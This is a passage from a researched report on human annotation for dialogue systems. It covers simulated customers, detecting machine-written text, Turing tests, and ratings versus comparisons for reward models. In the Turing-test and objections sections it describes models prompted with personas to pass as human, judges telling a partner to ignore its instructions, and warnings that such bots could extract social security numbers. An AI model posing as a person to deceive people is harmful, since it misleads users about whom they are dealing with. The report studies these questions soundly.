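| NatCS | 65% | 47% | 54% |
| Real calls from other domains | 63% | 57% | 60% |
| Real calls from the same domain | 67% | 62% | 64% |

Training a classifier on NatCS closed about four-fifths of the gap between training it on SGD and training it on real calls from other domains. The NatCS classifier's labels were right as often as those of the classifier trained on real calls, but it missed more of the turns it should have labelled, possibly because real customers state requests in ways that the participants in the acted calls hadn't thought of. This result is stronger evidence for NatCS than perplexity is, because it shows that some of what the classifier learned from acted calls also applied to real customers. However, recognising a request is only a small part of handling a call.

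### When a model plays the customer

Language models can now play the customer at far less cost than paid actors. The best-known example is tau-bench, a 2024 test with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One model receives a written description of the customer's goal and chats with the AI agent being tested. The agent has to follow company policy while using software tools to look up and change records. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the information requested. A successor, tau²-bench, followed in 2025, and many other tests of AI agents also use simulated users.

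*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated customers and people as scarce. In early 2026, two studies replaced the simulated customers in tau-bench with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models simulating users, using the same AI agent throughout. The models were too agreeable. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. People tended to give information gradually, while models often supplied names, order numbers and dates all at once. When people were unhappy, some complained that a fee was "ridiculous". Models more often changed the subject politely, though this finding is based on word-matching,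 which doesn't identify what a speaker was reacting to.

The AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher when most general-purpose models simulated the customer, reaching up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on those models would overestimate the agent. Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, success rates and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The closest model scored 76, while groups of people compared with one another scored about 93. The most capable models weren't reliably the closest, except within OpenAI's GPT series, so newer models alone may not close the gap. Adding a description of how people behave to one model's prompt made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall score from 71 to 65.

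*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with people. The study ran tau-bench five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then selected 18 retail tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%. This selection implies an average success rate of 50% with simulated customers. With people in the United States as customers, the average was similar, at 45%, but the rates differed more within groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39%.

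The way the researchers chose the tasks partly explains the first of these differences. An agent that normally completes a task one time in five still has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent would probably have done better on some of the "impossible" tasks in another run with the same simulated customer. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

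The agent's success rate also varied with who was talking to it. The agent succeeded in 51% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, although the second group had only 22 people. The simulated customer also predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated customer can't reveal such differences, because that customer has only one way of talking.

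### People with nothing at stake

Both studies use their human participants as the standard that models should meet, but these participants were paid to play customers with problems that weren't their own. The results therefore show how far models are from role-players, who may themselves differ from real customers.

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations in which a person played the customer and 45 in which a model did. They blamed the customer alone in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with models. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity and misunderstandings that people naturally introduce, but some of it may come from the role-play. A participant told to exchange two pairs of boots can overlook a line in the instructions and ask about only one, while a real customer with two pairs that don't fit is less likely to forget one.

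Role-players also have a harder time judging the outcome than real customers do, because they never receive the parcel and so can't discover that the agent changed the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that tau-bench's program had marked as failures. Part of the disagreement comes from the program, which accepts only one final database state and can miss other good solutions.

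Payment can also make role-players behave differently from real customers. Someone paid a fixed sum per conversation gains by finishing quickly, while a customer who is owed money gains by persisting. Byrne and colleagues found that some workers playing customers ignored the assistant or rushed through with short phrases, and excluded them from later tasks. This is sensible quality control, but it makes the customers in the data easier to deal with by removing behavior that companies have to deal with in real customers.

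The comparison with real calls in NatCS supports part of the assumption. Role-players with good instructions produced calls of realistic length that were useful for training a classifier, but the role-players were tidier and more businesslike than real customers. This difference can't be attributed only to their having nothing at stake, because the instructions, companies and agents also differed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, most models were more cooperative than role-players, so the two gaps may add up, leaving a model further from a real customer than either comparison shows.

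A 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, cited by Seshadri and colleagues, compared models with real customers using records of online shopping sessions, and found that the models' actions differed substantially from the shoppers'. To isolate the effect of having something at stake, researchers would need to vary the stake while keeping the task the same, for example by paying some role-players a bonus only if the agent grants their refund. A bonus of a few dollars is a smaller stake than a cancelled flight, but the comparison would show whether people argue longer or become angrier when the result matters to them. The amount of frustration in NatCS can't be used to test this, because the researchers who built the dataset set a minimum frequency for it in advance.

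## Can people judge whether a response sounds human?

Many annotation projects ask people to rate how human a model's response sounds. Developers use the ratings to compare models, and sometimes to train them. In a similar task, researchers rated extracts from service calls for realism and marked the speakers in acted calls slightly below real callers, even though all of them were people.

Annotators can take "Does this response sound human?" to mean whether a person seems to have written it, whether the wording is natural, or whether they like it. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes, "Oh no, I'm so sorry about your parcel! Let me sort that out for you." One annotator might suspect that a machine wrote this and find the wording perfectly natural, but dislike a machine claiming to be sorry. Another might think a person wrote it and like it for that reason. If the task asks for a single human-likeness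 score, a 3 out of 5 could reflect any of these judgments.

### Did a person write this?

Authorship is the easiest of these to check, because researchers know who wrote each text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested 780 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half of them judged texts from GPT-3, which was then among the most capable models, and half judged texts from its weaker predecessor, GPT-2. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words, a mix of human and machine texts. The five were all stories, all local news or all recipes. Workers chose from four answers, ranging from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". They also explained their answer or suggested a change that would make the passage seem more human.

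Workers correctly identified whether a human or a model wrote the text 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 group and 49.9% in the GPT-3 group, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers in the GPT-3 group also hardly agreed with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0 and 0.05. Even so, they chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time, almost as often as the GPT-2 group did.

The workers' explanations help account for this. In a sample of 150 explanations, workers commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content. They cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as signs of both human and machine authorship. One held the already outdated belief that AI usually has terrible grammar. Another attributed a GPT-3 story to a person because it described a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, a wish the worker thought a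 machine wouldn't understand.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new workers one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 task. Workers who read advice on what to look for were 52% accurate, and those who practiced with three pairs of human and machine texts were 53% accurate. Those who practiced on three passages with the answers explained did best, at 55%. Only this last improvement was statistically significant, and only when stories, news and recipes were combined. Workers who had this lesson commented on content twice as often as untrained workers, but their judgments were only slightly more accurate.

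The researchers also asked workers to rewrite passages to sound more human. Fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work.

### Five readers who could tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer got a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025). They hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and language models wrote the other half to the same titles. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing and editing. The majority vote of these five was wrong about only one article, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

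The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Mechanical Turk workers, 2021 | Frequent users, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro |
| Texts | Openings of just over 100 words | Articles of up to 1,000 words |
| Pay | $1.25 for five passages | $2 for each article |
| Explanation | A short answer | A paragraph and highlighted passages |
| Verdict | Each worker's own | Majority of five |

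Russell and colleagues also gave the first 60 of these long articles to four people who didn't use language models for writing, with the same pay and instructions. These four labelled 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones as machine-written. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.4. More text and more effort are therefore not enough by themselves, and experience looks like the main difference.

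However, the groups were tiny, and after one of the first five recruits did almost perfectly, the researchers hired four more people with a similar background.

Experience helps because the models of 2024 had recognisable habits. They overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", often listed things in threes, and kept reusing the same names for people. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. People without this experience treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. GPT-3 hadn't gone through the post-training that gives assistants much of their style, so familiarity with chatbots would probably have helped less in 2021.

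The near-perfect result also depends on voting. Individually, the five frequent users were right about 91% of the time across all 300 articles. If their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be wrong on only about two of the 300. They also watched for different things, which helped. One noticed names, another asked whether quotations sounded natural, and another followed how the article flowed. Voting would not have helped the workers who judged GPT-3, because a majority of guesses that are each right half the time is also right only half the time.

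Individual frequent users could do badly. One treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author and caught 17% of the articles by o1-pro, which used both freely. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the habits the readers had listed, this reader caught none of its articles. Another, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI-generated ones in the batch that included Claude's. A developer who relied on such readers would have to keep checking their accuracy as models change.

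### A conversation with the machine

In a Turing test, the judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and can ask them questions before saying which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by students and paid online participants.

The result depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4.5 convinced the judge it was human in 73% of its games when the prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. That fell to 36% when the prompt only gave some background about the game and told it to convince the judge it was human. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona prompt convinced the judge 59% of the time.

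Judges chose the machine over a real person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A model can match their idea of a person better than an actual person does, especially when the person hasn't been told to act young and use slang. Judges' ideas about machines can also make a crude program look human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, convinced judges in 23% of its games, sometimes because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

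Using people's judgments of whether a response sounds human as training data is a problem, because a model rewarded for seeming human would learn the judges' stereotype of a person, including the slang and typing errors.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found that judges in Finland did similarly poorly. They had expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail to pass as human there, partly because everyday Finnish differs so much from formal Finnish. The model wrote its own role prompt, and the researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which removed length as a possible clue. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

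Half of the judges looked at language first, but when judges relied on language, most often on colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right. They did somewhat better when they looked for memories, tastes and emotions.

Frequent chatbot users were no better than other judges in Jones and Bergen's games. This seems to contradict the study of articles, but the tasks were quite different. Messages in the games were limited to 300 characters, which left little room for the habits that give away an AI-written article, and the persona prompt replaced the polished style that experienced readers recognise. Jones and Bergen also asked judges how often they used chatbots, whereas the expert readers in the study of articles used them to write and edit.

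Judges in the games did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions, although few tried either. An annotator who reads a finished response can't use these tactics.

People also lean towards answering "human" when they judge one partner or text at a time. About two-thirds of the answers in Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment were "human", although half the texts came from the model. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an older test in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. The players were right in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot. A paired task prevents this bias because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

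Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether people could recognise someone they knew. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it imitate that researcher in chats with friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When a friend and the system both imitated the researcher, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so knowing the researcher gave the judges no clear advantage. However, the experiment could have detected only a large advantage.

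Developers might use a model instead of people to judge whether a response sounds human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two written dialogues took place between two people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time. For speech, people still seem to be better judges than models. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of nine models and 45% for the average model.

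### Does it sound natural?

An annotator can judge whether a reply suits a conversation without guessing who wrote it. In 2020, Google replaced the vague idea of human-likeness with two yes-or-no labels when evaluating its chatbot Meena. A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. It is specific if it relates to this conversation and isn't so generic that it would fit almost any other. If a user mentions having just moved to Lisbon, "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, while "Have you found a flat near the river?" is both.

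The sensibleness and specificity average is the mean of two percentages. If annotators mark 80% of a chatbot's replies as sensible and 60% as specific, it scores 70%. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the two labels correlated highly with workers' answers when the researchers asked whether a reply was "humanlike". The researchers preferred the labels because workers found them easier to understand and because they penalise dull, vague replies. Agreement between workers was still modest. On specificity, they agreed 66% of the time, with an alpha of about 0.30.

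Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, added a label for how interesting a reply was. Its developers also trained the model on the labels so that it could score its own candidate replies and discard weak ones. None of the three labels measures whether a reply is true, so a chatbot that invents a refund date can still be rated sensible and specific.

Such scores are also hard to compare between projects. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) used the same two labels, with five workers voting on each turn. It collected new scores for human conversations instead of using Meena's, partly because the questions read differently in another language.

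The traditional measure of naturalness for synthetic speech is the mean opinion score, which is the average of listeners' ratings of short clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A voice's score depends on what else the listeners heard, because people tend to use the whole scale whether the clips range from terrible to excellent or only from good to excellent. Speech researchers call this range-equalising bias, and Cooper and Yamagishi studied it in 2023 by repeating listening tests with fewer and fewer of the weaker systems. The same recording can earn a 4 when the other voices are crude and less when they are good. Developers who compare synthetic voices with voice role-play recordings therefore need to put both in the same test.

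### Do people like it better?

Chatbots often sound friendly on the assumption that users want them to. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, tested this by measuring the tone of responses that people had already compared. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2 to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said", and how likely it is to follow "It said":

HumT = log(P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said"))

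A score above 0 means the text is more typical of a person speaking. "Hello!" scores above 0, and a piece of computer code below it. Text with pronouns such as "I" and warm words tends to score high, while text with long words and analytical language tends to score low. The method uses only the first 300 characters, where chatbots usually put their pleasantries.

To check the measure, four students labelled texts as human-like in tone or not. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) above 0.6. They knew the project, which probably helped, but their agreement was far higher than the near-zero agreement on authorship. People can share an idea of what a human voice sounds like and still be unable to tell who wrote a text. The scores are consistent with this, since chatbot responses scored higher on average than web text, most of which people had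 written.

Cheng and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts in five datasets. The preferred responses were less human-like on average in all five. The gap was largest in PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about contested values, with about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Preferred responses in PRISM averaged about 0.04 and rejected ones about 0.08. These are logarithms of ratios of about 1.04 and 1.08, so the preferred responses were about 4% less human-like by this measure.

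Greetings were an exception. People preferred responses that were about 3% more human-like, such as "Hi! How can I help you?" over "State your query." This difference wasn't statistically significant, so the usual preference for less human-like responses seems to have disappeared rather than reversed.

A 4% difference is small, and tone may not be its cause. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected response begins by saying that the request is no problem and the assistant can help, while the preferred one immediately lists ways to do it. An annotator who wanted the answer would choose the preferred response regardless of tone.

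A second experiment came closer to isolating tone. Cheng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on 500 pairs in which the preferred response was also the less human-like one. Paid annotators then compared the new model with the original on 500 prompts where the new model's response was clearly less human-like. They preferred the new model for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a gap that chance could easily produce. This suggests that most users wouldn't miss the human-like tone, but it doesn't show that they dislike it.

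The annotators' comments show why an average can mislead. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" and "personable", while others found it too friendly. Those who preferred the new model said it got to the point, and one of them objected to an AI implying it was sorry when it had no feelings.

### Should developers train models to sound human?

The case for training a model to sound human is clearest when the model has to stand in for a person. For example, the simulated customers used to test AI agents are overly polite. Making them sound more human would improve the tests without deceiving anyone.

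*HAL* (2026) describes one way to train for this. It uses 557 games from Jones and Bergen's transcripts, where the true author of every message is known. A language model tried to pick out the human in each game and gave its reasons. The researchers used its accuracy to decide which reasons to keep, then condensed those into a short list of characteristics to train towards. Knowing who wrote each message avoids learning from judges who were fooled, but the people in the transcripts were trying to prove in a few minutes that they were human, which isn't how most people talk.

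There is also some evidence that a human tone suits certain conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that found people preferred more empathetic language when they wanted emotional support. Their own less human-like model improved on several parts of a standard benchmark but did worse on the ordinary chat part, where the approved answers include openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!"

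The first objection to training models to sound human is that it could help them deceive people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones describes the Turing test as a game in which the model's task is to lie, and says the models seem very good at it. Bergen warns that people could use such bots to obtain social security numbers or win votes. The experiments didn't test whether these schemes would work, but every judge knew that one of the two partners was a machine and tried to identify it. People who suspect nothing are presumably easier to fool.

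The evidence on overreliance, or trusting a model more than one should, is less direct. Cheng and colleagues found that human-like responses also tended to sound socially close (correlation 0.87) and warm (0.45). Earlier studies link both qualities to overreliance, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether their own annotators trusted the human-like responses more. They also used the same GPT-2 method to measure closeness, warmth and human-likeness, which may have inflated the correlations.

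Both objections apply more to a model that presents itself as a person than to one that writes naturally. If a user mentions the feeling of sun on their skin, a model can reply in plain, idiomatic English without saying that it can imagine how comforting that must be. Annotators could use one label for whether a reply sounds natural and another for whether it claims a body or feelings. A developer could then reward natural wording and penalise such claims, whereas a single score for human-likeness is likely to reward both.

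## What does a score on a scale add to a ranking?

A yes-or-no label can record whether a reply claims to have feelings, but most qualities come in degrees. If two answers to a customer both invent a refund date, scores of 2 and 1 out of 5 would show that neither is fit to send, which a pairwise comparison would not.

Scores like these are absolute ratings. Annotators can also grade a comparison by saying that one response is "slightly better" or "much better" than the other. People call both Likert scales, but a graded preference only describes how two responses compare, so an annotator can choose "slightly better" whether both are excellent or both are useless.

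The chip company Nvidia collected both kinds of judgement about the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) published absolute ratings of 21,362 responses. Later that year, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published the annotators' graded preferences between pairs of these responses. After rating two responses to a prompt, an annotator chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". If both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, the annotator could instead mark neither as valid.

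The guidelines defined each strength. Annotators could choose "slightly better" only if the two responses followed the instructions equally well and were equally correct. They chose "much better" if, for example, one answer was correct and the other wasn't. They couldn't call two responses equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice. If they saw no difference, they had to prefer the shorter response.

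### Fitting a reward model to scores

A reward model that learns from absolute ratings tries to predict the score itself, which statisticians call regression. The model reads a prompt and a response and produces a number, r. If the annotator's score was s, the penalty is usually the squared error:

penalty = (r − s)²

If an annotator gave a response a 4 and the model predicts 3, the penalty is 1. If the model predicts 2, the penalty is 4, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If two annotators gave the same response a 2 and a 4, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is 3, the mean of their scores.

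The Bradley-Terry method for comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards, whereas squared error ties each reward to the annotators' scale. In HelpSteer2, a 4 means perfectly helpful, a 3 mostly helpful and a 0 not helpful. One of Wang and colleagues' models, whose final training used comparisons, gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test. A reward of −5 from that model is hard to interpret without knowing the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

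Scores on a scale help when a developer wants to choose demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. With a model trained on ratings, the developer can keep every response that scores above 3.5. A model trained on comparisons can pick the best of ten responses to a prompt, but the developer can't tell from its output whether all ten are bad.

The drawback of squared error is that it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and a 3 from one annotator as equal to a 3 from another. Either assumption can be wrong. One annotator might give a 3 to any answer with a small mistake, while another saves 3 for answers that barely help, and the model would get the same target for both kinds of answer.

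A scale with fixed steps also forces annotators to choose between adjacent scores. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that people's preferences vary continuously, so deciding whether a borderline case is a 3 or a 4 adds noise. Comparisons have a similar problem when two responses are about equally good and the annotator has to pick one.

### Lenient and strict annotators

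Annotators differ considerably in how they use a scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on experts who rated the aesthetic quality of images from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

If everyone rates every response, leniency doesn't change the order of the responses, because it adds the same amount to each score. But most projects divide the work. Suppose a strict and a lenient annotator would both rank four responses A, B, C, D, but the lenient one scores each response three points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. To save money, the developer has each response rated only once. If the strict annotator rates A and the lenient one rates C, A gets a 4 and C gets a 5, so C ranks above A even though both annotators prefer A.

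In the first split below, the strict annotator rates A and D, and the lenient one rates B and C. In the second, the strict annotator rates A and B, and the lenient one rates C and D. Each adjusted score is the original score minus that annotator's average.

| Response | Strict score | Lenient score | First split, raw | First split, adjusted | Second split, raw | Second split, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
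| A (best) | 4 | 7 | 4 | +1.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 6 | +0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | +0.5 |
| D (worst) | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |

In the first split, the raw scores put B and C above A, although both annotators think A is the best. The strict annotator's average is 2.5 and the lenient one's is 5.5. Subtracting each annotator's average from their scores restores the correct order.

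In the second split, the strict annotator happened to get the two best responses. Subtracting each annotator's average removes a real difference in quality along with the difference in strictness, so C ties with A and beats B. Developers can make this less likely by assigning each annotator many responses at random, or by having everyone rate a few of the same ones.

Subtracting an annotator's average score doesn't correct for a habit of giving mostly 1s and 5s. The z-score does this by also dividing by the annotator's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. But z-scores don't correct for uneven steps between points on the scale, and they can't reconcile two annotators who put the responses in different orders.

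Both corrections also remove some of the information about absolute quality that made ratings attractive. After the adjustment, a score of 0 means "average for this annotator", whether the average response was excellent or unusable. If all four responses in the example had invented a refund date, their adjusted scores could be unchanged.

Comparisons avoid the problem because the same person judges both responses, so that person's leniency cancels out. Annotators for HelpSteer2 rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which gives ratings some of the same benefit. Wang and colleagues found that this helped annotators give more consistent scores.

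### Are comparisons more reliable?

Researchers have often assumed that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on German-to-English machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" allowed. The researchers also repeated some items to check whether each student's judgments were consistent.

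| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after converting to z-scores | 0.28 | – |
| Students' agreement with themselves (alpha) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy students found the task (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 5.7 |

Students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who rated them, and found the task slightly easier, but the difference in consistency could have been due to chance. Agreement between students was low and about the same in both formats. Converting the ratings to z-scores produced a statistically significant improvement over the raw ratings, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about how to use the scale.

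Agreement depended more on which students were included than on the task format. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent students who gave ratings, agreement on the adjusted ratings rose to 0.51. Among the students who compared pairs instead, the five most self-consistent reached 0.39.

The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of data and used it to improve a translation system. They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Ratings may have done better partly because there were more of them, since each pair of translations supplied two ratings but only one comparison. Both gains came from small datasets and a kind of translation system that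 is now obsolete.

The ratings may have worked because they were collected carefully. Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to use about 148,000 star ratings from users of a shopping site to improve translations of product titles. That attempt failed, and they suspected the ratings were too unreliable.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts judging the beauty of images agreed with the group somewhat more when they compared images than when they rated them. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the advantage of comparisons is modest here, and annotators judging chatbots may behave differently.

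### When ratings and comparisons conflict

Two formats can be equally reliable and still give different answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and pairwise comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The ratings and comparisons favoured the same response, or both gave a tie, for only 40.6% of pairs.

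Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats picked opposite winners in 14% of pairs.

It is also unclear how much of the conflict comes from the format, because different groups of 13 workers did the ratings and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one worker's comparisons and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so the two formats conflicted about as much as workers using a single format did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the combined verdicts of three workers should be steadier than one worker's, so the format may still have some effect.

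Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators each did both tasks, and their verdicts on the two matched more often than the Mechanical Turk workers' did. This also suggests that many of the workers' mismatches arose because different people did the two tasks, though the two studies used different responses.

The workers' explanations give better evidence that the format can change what people look at. One prompt was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named PersonX and PersonY once each. Neither response contained a blank. The first was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the second was a rambling story that revealed the answer at the end.

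Workers who compared the two responses preferred the story to the short question by two votes to one, and one called the question "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who rated the responses gave the question a 4 and the story a 2, and they listed the prompt's rules that the story broke, such as those about the word limit and repeated names.

In a second example where ratings and comparisons conflicted, both responses were decent. Raters gave them a 6 and a 7, mostly explaining why each met the requirements. Workers making comparisons looked for a difference between the two and preferred the one rated 6. A comparison can therefore depend on a feature that a rater would hardly notice. These examples don't show that raters always care more about accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' summary mentions a case in which raters favoured a denser response and people making comparisons favoured accuracy.

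The format people used to judge responses also affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using judgements from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses to each of 553 prompts, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the win rate rose by 5.3 percentage points with the rating-trained model and 11.2 with the comparison-trained one. When people gave ratings, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points.

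Bansal and colleagues concluded that each format favours models trained on the same format. The evidence supports this only for comparisons, because a difference of 0.7 points on 553 prompts is too small to mean much. However, the comparison-trained model's clear lead disappeared when people rated the responses instead of comparing them, so a developer who evaluates models only by comparison could overestimate the benefit of training on comparisons.

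### A matched test

Testing whether ratings or preferences train a better reward model requires both kinds of judgement about the same responses, preferably from the same people. Wang and colleagues built HelpSteer2-Preference for this comparison. They trained versions of one Llama model on either the ratings or the preferences and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model earns a point when it gives the better response the higher reward, and the overall score is the average of its scores in four categories, including safety and reasoning.

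| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The best rating-trained model and the best model trained only on preferences are effectively tied, differing by 0.3 points, or roughly nine prompts. The preference-trained model needed data on the strength of each preference to score that well. Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so the model learned more from the clearest cases.

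The paper also tested an older method that requires the two rewards to be further apart when the preference is stronger. It scored 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. That method treats "much better" as a fixed distance, the same assumption of equal steps that causes problems for ratings.

RewardBench probably understates the value of ratings, because it measures only whether a model can pick the better of two responses. A model gets no credit for correctly rating both as poor. Ratings did as well as comparisons even though the test was designed around comparisons, and developers can also use ratings to see how good a response is.

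Using both formats worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that preferences capture differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Some of these preferences may reflect the instruction to choose the shorter response when everything else was equal, rather than a perceived difference in quality.

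The results also depend on heavy filtering. Before filtering, agreement on the graded preferences had a kappa of 0.49, close to the 0.47 for helpfulness ratings at the start of the project. The figure for preferences rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. Much of that increase is automatic, because the filter removes disagreement. For the ratings, the researchers and Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, discarded about half of all annotations. The tie between the two formats therefore applies to carefully cleaned data, and noisier data might favour one of them.

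A more recent comparison, from image generation, favours ratings. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes two reward models for aesthetic quality and texture, one trained on ratings and the other on preferences. The developers found that the one trained on ratings led to better-looking images with fewer flaws, and credited the extra information in absolute scores. The two sets of judgements were less closely matched than Nvidia's, since they covered images from the same generators but not necessarily the same images. Judging whether an image looks good also differs from judging whether an answer is helpful.

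### Five scores or one impression?

Ratings also let a developer ask about several qualities at once. Annotators for HelpSteer2 scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Wang and colleagues trained reward models that predict all five scores. In principle, such a model can show that a response is correct but long-winded, which a single score could not show.

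This works only if annotators judge the qualities separately. Psychologists have known since at least 1920 that people often don't. In the halo effect, an overall impression colours the scores on separate qualities, so that a response the annotator likes also seems more accurate and better organised. The HelpSteer2 scores contain some signs of this:

| Quality | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Correlation with helpfulness |
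|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

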